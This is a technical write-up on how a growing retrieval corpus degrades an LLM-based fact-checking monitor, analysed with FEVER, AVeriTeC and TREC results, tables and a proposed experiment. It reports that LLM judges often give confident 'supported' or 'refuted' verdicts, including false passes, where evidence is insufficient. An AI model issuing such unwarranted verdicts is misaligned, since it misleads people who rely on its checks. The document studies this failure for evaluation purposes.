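| Correct verdicts on claims with evidence (of 128) | 101 | 101 |
| Correct abstentions (of 65) | 49 | 14 |
| All correct verdicts (of 193) | 150 | 115 |

Retrieval got worse, almost entirely in the first search. The chance that complete evidence reached the pool fell from 1 to 0.87, while the chance that the reranker then passed it on to the packet stayed at about 0.98. Yet the number of correct verdicts on these 128 claims did not fall. Some verdicts probably changed in each direction. The judge may also have found other passages that settled the claim, remembered the fact from training, or guessed.

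The net loss of 35 correct verdicts comes entirely from the 65 claims labeled "not enough information", where correct abstentions fell from 49 to 14. With the full collection, 48 of the 51 errors on these claims were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and the other three were technical failures.

The most likely explanation is that related passages prompt the judge to give a verdict when it should abstain. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store held nothing on the claim's subject, and the monitor got 38 right. For the other 26, the store held sentences that annotators had recorded for a similar claim, and the monitor got only 11 right. Packets for the 39 would normally have contained passages too, but on unrelated subjects, and the judge evidently ignored them. The full Wikipedia has pages on nearly every subject, so when it was the store, almost all 65 claims had related passages. Comparing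 the 39 claims with the 26 isn't a proper experiment, because the 26 are variants of other claims in the test and may be harder for that reason.

The small stores also made abstention unusually easy. The test compares about 50 passages with 20.8 million, and much of the decline may come from the first few related passages added rather than the last ten million. Doubling a corpus that already covers its subjects well might cause a much smaller decline.

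Packet length can't explain the loss. Eight passages of two sentences make a short text, and the limit was the same in both conditions.

The team had used the 293 claims while developing the monitor, so they also tested it on 714 new FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims against the full Wikipedia. The monitor was right on about 70% of the claims labeled "supported" or "refuted" and on 28% of those labeled "not enough information". The team didn't run these claims against a small store, so the results confirm the weakness but don't show how much of it came from the store's growth.

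### Whether the labels are right

Some of those 48 decisive verdicts may be correct. FEVER's annotators did not read all of Wikipedia, and earlier checks found that they missed a good deal of evidence. A search of 20.8 million passages could find a sentence that settles a claim they left undecided. Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the passages justified the verdicts.

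The conclusion depends heavily on how many of the 48 verdicts were justified. If 12 were, the loss would shrink from 35 claims to 23. If all 48 were, the monitor would have been right on 163 claims with the full collection, compared with 150 with the small stores, and there would be no decline to explain. That seems unlikely, because the same judge decided wrongly on more than half of the 26 claims above, although nobody audited those labels either. Two people could read the 48 short packets in about a day, but nobody has done so.

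Two readers would be better than one for judging whether a passage supports a claim, because readers often disagree. In the 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track at TREC, systems wrote answers with citations to a collection of 113.5 million web passages, and assessors graded whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' grades with GPT-4o's on 6,742 sentences. The assessors found no support for 2,338 sentences and GPT-4o for only 1,211, and the two gave the same grade, on a three-level scale, 56% of the time. GPT-4o was not necessarily too lenient, since another person who regraded 537 cases from the study agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors.

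The two AVeriTeC competitions come closer to the missing audit. After each one, people read a sample of the evidence that systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people judged the evidence insufficient in the first competition, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" 72% of the time. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports 70% for the second. Systems answered "supported", which is a false pass for a monitor, in 12% of the insufficient cases in the first competition and 30% in the second.

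These labels describe the evidence each system had, so a missed page elsewhere in the collection can't make them wrong. The samples were small, though, and the scoring encouraged guessing. About two thirds of the claims were false and only 4% to 12% lacked evidence, so some teams never let their systems abstain. Unwarranted decisions are common, but a judge might make fewer of them if the scoring didn't encourage guessing.

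### AVeriTeC changed the evidence as well as the size

The 29-point drop on AVeriTeC is the hardest result in the study to interpret, even though it looks like the strongest, because the form of the evidence, the amount of text given to the judge and the size of the store all changed together. The small stores held questions and answers that annotators had written with the verdict in view, while the full collections held text from archived web pages. The judge also went from an average of fewer than three notes per claim to as many as eight passages of up to 2,400 characters.

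The errors also affected different types of claims. Correct verdicts on refuted claims dropped from 42 to 20 out of 66, and on supported claims from 17 to 14 out of 21. Only four of the 29 lost correct verdicts were on claims labeled as lacking evidence or having conflicting evidence. In both conditions, the monitor scored below the 66% that a program would get by always answering "refuted".

Missing pages don't appear to explain the decline, since accuracy fell at least as much for claims with no cited pages missing. Of the 99 claims whose annotators cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their collection. The number judged correctly fell from 26 to 13 among those 39, and from 38 to 23 among the other 60. All the cited pages reached the packet for only six claims, and even then the passages chosen may not have included the relevant paragraph.

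*Face the Facts!* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much the form of the evidence can affect retrieval. The study searched for evidence on claims from the British fact-checking site Full Fact. Its best retriever put a relevant chunk in the first ten results for every claim when the corpus held the fact-checkers' own articles, but for 68% of claims when the corpus held only the sources those articles cite. An article about a claim repeats the claim's wording, which a statistical table or a government report usually doesn't.

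The software that copied web pages into the AVeriTeC collections also failed on some pages with evidence, which no search can fix. One team in the 2024 competition found at least one such failure for 297 of 500 claims (59%), close to the 61% of claims with missing pages in the later study. A page can be listed in the corpus while its text is absent or garbled, so an operator won't detect the problem by counting documents.

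In another respect, the collections make the task too easy, because the organizers built them by running web searches with the annotators' questions and answers, which a monitor never has. For 20 claims, Akhtar and colleagues report how often different web searches found complete evidence.

| Web search with | Complete evidence found |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
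| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the organizers' queries | 19 of 20 |

The team that won in 2025 searched the ready-made collection using only the claim as the query. By this count, searching the open web the same way would have failed to find complete evidence for 14 of the 20 claims. Building the collection had therefore solved much of the retrieval problem before the competition began.

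The winning scores of the two competitions, 63% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, can't show a decline either. Both competitions give credit only when the verdict is right and the evidence is good enough, but for 2025 the organizers replaced a loose test of word overlap with a stricter test of the evidence. They also limited the 2025 systems to open models on a single graphics card and an average of one minute per claim.

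### Correct verdicts that the program overturned

Some of the loss occurs after the judge has finished. In the monitor that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, a program checks the judge's reply against four rules and changes it to an abstention if it breaks any of them. First, at least one passage must point the same way as the verdict. The program overturned the Labor Day verdict because no passage did. Second, a "supported" verdict needs evidence for the whole claim. Third, if passages point both ways, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". Fourth, if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", another model call checks that the passages establish who said what and when.

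In the small stores, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They overturned ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions, and the other nine changes did not affect accuracy. The quotation check intervened ten times and accounted for seven of the ten correct verdicts lost. It examined the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb of speaking.

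Because the team saved each verdict before and after the rules, the counts of correct verdicts can be separated.

| | Small stores | Full collections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, before the rules | 149 | 116 | −33 |
| Wikipedia, after the rules | 150 | 115 | −35 |
| AVeriTeC, before the rules | 71 | 49 | −22 |
| AVeriTeC, after the rules | 65 | 36 | −29 |

The rules have little effect on Wikipedia, but on AVeriTeC they account for 7 of the 29 lost verdicts. Someone who saw only the final accuracy would have attributed those losses to the search or the judge. Better rules could recover some of them with little effort. In five small-store cases like the Labor Day claim, the judge's reasoning and passage ratings supported the correct verdict, but the judge entered the opposite one. A rule that took the verdict from the ratings would have been right in all five.

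A benchmark gives equal weight to overturning a correct verdict and preventing a false pass, but a monitor's operator may consider one more important than the other. The rule about conflicting passages changed only verdicts that were already wrong, so removing every rule would be a mistake.

### Other judges with the same packets

To test whether the problem was specific to one model, the team gave ten judges identical packets drawn from the small stores. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, ranging from 17 claims for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 82 for the judge that abstained most. Larger models did not consistently abstain less, since the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28 claims. On 26 claims, at least seven judges abstained, which suggests that those claims or packets are difficult for models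 in general. Nobody checked whether each packet contained enough evidence to judge the claim, so some abstentions may have been correct.

The judge in the main experiment was therefore the least likely of the ten to abstain on these claims. That probably helped it with the small stores and may have hurt it with the full Wikipedia, where it abstained too rarely. A more cautious judge might have lost fewer than 35 verdicts, but the team did not run the other nine on the full collections.

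Changing only the judge can affect accuracy more than any corpus change in this study. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) tested several models in the last step of a web-searching fact-checker on 500 AVeriTeC claims.

| Final judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on AVeriTeC | 62.6% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o with no evidence at all | 53.2% |

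GPT-4o did worse with the evidence than without it. The trained model's lead is less impressive because 61% of these claims are false, and a model learns in training how often each label occurs. Akhtar and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the 14-billion-parameter model in the winning 2025 system with GPT-4o. The score fell from 33% to 27%, though they had not adjusted the system for GPT-4o. A stronger general model isn't necessarily a better judge, at least when measured against one set of labels.

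### Identical requests with different verdicts

The judge's output was not repeatable in the main experiment, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search a second time on the small stores, the judge received exactly the same text for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20. With the full collections, it changed 32 verdicts, including 10 from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. The server's reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests may be the cause, but the team did not isolate it.

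The changes nearly cancel in the total, so they don't undermine the main result. The loss on Wikipedia was 34 verdicts in the second runs instead of 35. But the changes do make differences of a few points between search methods unreliable.

### Searching again

The team also tried several ways of searching again for evidence that a single search had missed. The simplest is a *gate*, in which a model reads the packet and either accepts it or names a missing fact to search for. This can run for up to three rounds. A *question ledger* writes up to three questions before the first search and up to three follow-up queries afterward. A *tool agent* decides when to search, read and rerank, with up to six searches per claim.

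| Procedure, full collections | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | about 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Single search, second run | about 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Gate | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Question ledger | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Tool agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

None of these methods came close to the small-store scores of 81%, 74% and 65%. On the two Wikipedia sets, the agent scored the same as a second run of the single search but used eight or nine times as many model calls. In a later run on a more stable server, the gate gained between one and four points, the best result for any of these methods on Wikipedia. On the 714 new claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, with an interval from −5.2 to +2.1.

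The saved packets show why. The ledger changed the packet for about four claims in five but completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each set. The agent found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 Wikipedia claims but kept it in the packet for only 85, while the single search delivered it for 109. The Wikipedia loss was on claims that have no evidence, and more searching can't supply it. The agent correctly abstained on more of the 238 new claims without evidence (90, against 67), but more errors on the other claims offset this gain.

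A fourth method clearly hurt accuracy. It planned a chain of questions, such as "Who founded Acme?" and then "Where was Mira born?", and checked each answer against a quotation before using it in the next query. Checking the claim about Acme requires this kind of chain. But accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points even with the small stores, largely because the 9-billion-parameter model often failed to produce a valid plan or answer, which the team counted as an error. A larger model might be able to follow the method.

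Results from other teams are mixed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that three teams in the 2024 competition benefited from several rounds of search. In 2025, the team with an iterative method came fourth. The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), used a simple search and gave its judge a long context. Repeated search seems most likely to help when a capable model writes the queries and the evidence exists but shares few words with the claim. The search agent that kept its accuracy while its corpus grew eightfold met both conditions, and the pages added to its corpus were unrelated to the questions.

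Tests of newer systems with web access don't show which stage causes the decline. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) allowed live web search as well as a prepared collection. The best of six systems scored 0.55 on a measure that, like AVeriTeC's, requires both adequate evidence and a correct verdict. This score isn't comparable with the others because the claims combine pictures with text. It also combines search and judgment, so it can't show which of them caused the remaining errors. A strong 2026 model might well abstain more reliably than the 9-billion-parameter judge when it sees related passages. Testing this would require only the saved packets and a few hundred model calls.

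### An experiment that separates the causes

TREC already uses part of the design needed to find which stage causes the decline. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the same task. In one, every team writes its answers from the same ranked list of passages, and in the other, each team does its own searching. If a team uses the same writing model in both, the difference between its scores comes from retrieval.

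However, a shared list can still be incomplete. The top-ranked retrieval system's first 100 results contained only 23% of the passages that assessors judged relevant, and the organizers' own list did no better. TREC's collection also stays the same size. A test of corpus growth therefore needs more comparisons, each changing one factor at a time.

| Contrast | What the difference in accuracy measures |
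|---|---|
| Small corpus against a larger one that contains it | The total effect of the added documents |
| Missing evidence added to the candidate pool | Loss in the first search |
| Missing evidence added to the packet instead | Further loss in reranking and selection |
| Hard distractors replaced with neutral text of equal length | Harm from what the distractors contain |
| Neutral text removed | Harm from length alone |
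| The same claim with its evidence deleted from the corpus | Whether the monitor abstains when it should |
| Verdicts before and after the program's rules | Loss in validation |

The corpora should be nested, so that each contains everything in the one before, and the claims and their evidence should stay fixed. Four or five sizes would show whether the damage comes early or late as the corpus grows, which two sizes can't. Even the smallest corpus should contain several passages on each claim's subject, because abstaining was artificially easy with the small Wikipedia stores. It would also help to grow the corpus once with random documents and once with documents on the same subjects, since patents from the same branches of chemistry did far more harm than random ones.

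When the experimenter inserts missing evidence into a packet, it should replace the lowest-ranked distractor of similar length. Otherwise the packet gets longer, and the added length could also affect accuracy. The inserted passage should go where the reranker would have put it, because position affects many judges. If accuracy recovers, the judge was able to use the evidence, and the problem was that the search didn't retrieve it. If accuracy doesn't recover, a better search wouldn't have helped with those claims.

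Replacing the distractors with neutral text changes what those passages say but keeps the evidence, the number of passages and the total length the same. Bernardelle and colleagues used an article about llamas as neutral text. If accuracy rises when the llama text replaces company profiles in a packet about Acme, the content of the profiles was lowering it. If accuracy doesn't rise, the judge may be having trouble with length, which the next contrast tests by removing the neutral text.

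Claims without evidence need the most care. It is better to delete the evidence for a claim that had some than to rely on an old "not enough information" label, because the experimenter knows what was removed. Other documents may still support the claim, so people have to read the packets and decide whether each one is sufficient, without seeing the monitor's verdict. An automated judge is a doubtful substitute because tracing errors to a stage depends on judging individual cases correctly. A grader can misjudge many cases and still rank systems well, since its errors average out over a system's answers. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026), from another TREC track, reports that an automatic grader ranked systems in nearly the same order as human assessors did. GPT-4o's support grades also ranked systems much as assessors' grades did, but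 matched them on only 56% of sentences.

The experiment also must be larger than previous ones. If two conditions give different results on 20% of claims, a test needs roughly 600 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, and about 1,700 for three points. Each condition should run at least twice because the judge's inconsistency adds noise to the results.

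### Why the loss has no fixed percentages

The contrasts can't show what percentage of the decline comes from search and what percentage from distractors, because the causes affect one another. Suppose the monitor's accuracy on claims that have evidence was 80% in the small corpus and 60% in the large one.

| Large corpus | Hard distractors | Neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence as the search delivered it | 60% | 65% |
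| Missing evidence inserted | 68% | 80% |

Inserting the evidence alone gains 8 points, replacing the distractors alone gains 5, and doing both gains 20. The extra 7 points require both changes, so there are two arithmetically correct ways to divide the gain, depending on which change comes first. If the operator improves the search first, the search accounts for 8 points and the distractors for 12. In the opposite order, the search accounts for 15 and the distractors for 5.

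Fixing both problems can help more than the sum of the gains from fixing each alone, because either remaining problem limits the benefit of fixing the other. If the evidence for a claim is missing, the judge can't reach a well-founded verdict however clean the packet is, so removing distractors mostly turns wrong decisions into abstentions. If the evidence is present but surrounded by hard distractors, the judge still gets some claims wrong. The separate gains can also add up to more than the combined gain, since a judge that has memorized a fact in training may need neither change.

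The shares also depend on the mix of claims. On Wikipedia, accuracy on claims with evidence was 79% with both collections, while accuracy on claims labeled "not enough information" fell from 75% to 22%. Those claims made up a third of the test, so overall accuracy fell by 18 points. The drop would have been 5 points if they had made up a tenth of the test, and 27 points if they had made up half. A monitor that checks a model prone to inventing details will receive many more such claims than one that checks summaries of well-known facts. To predict the effect of growth, an operator therefore needs the accuracy for each kind of claim under each condition, and how often each kind occurs in real use.
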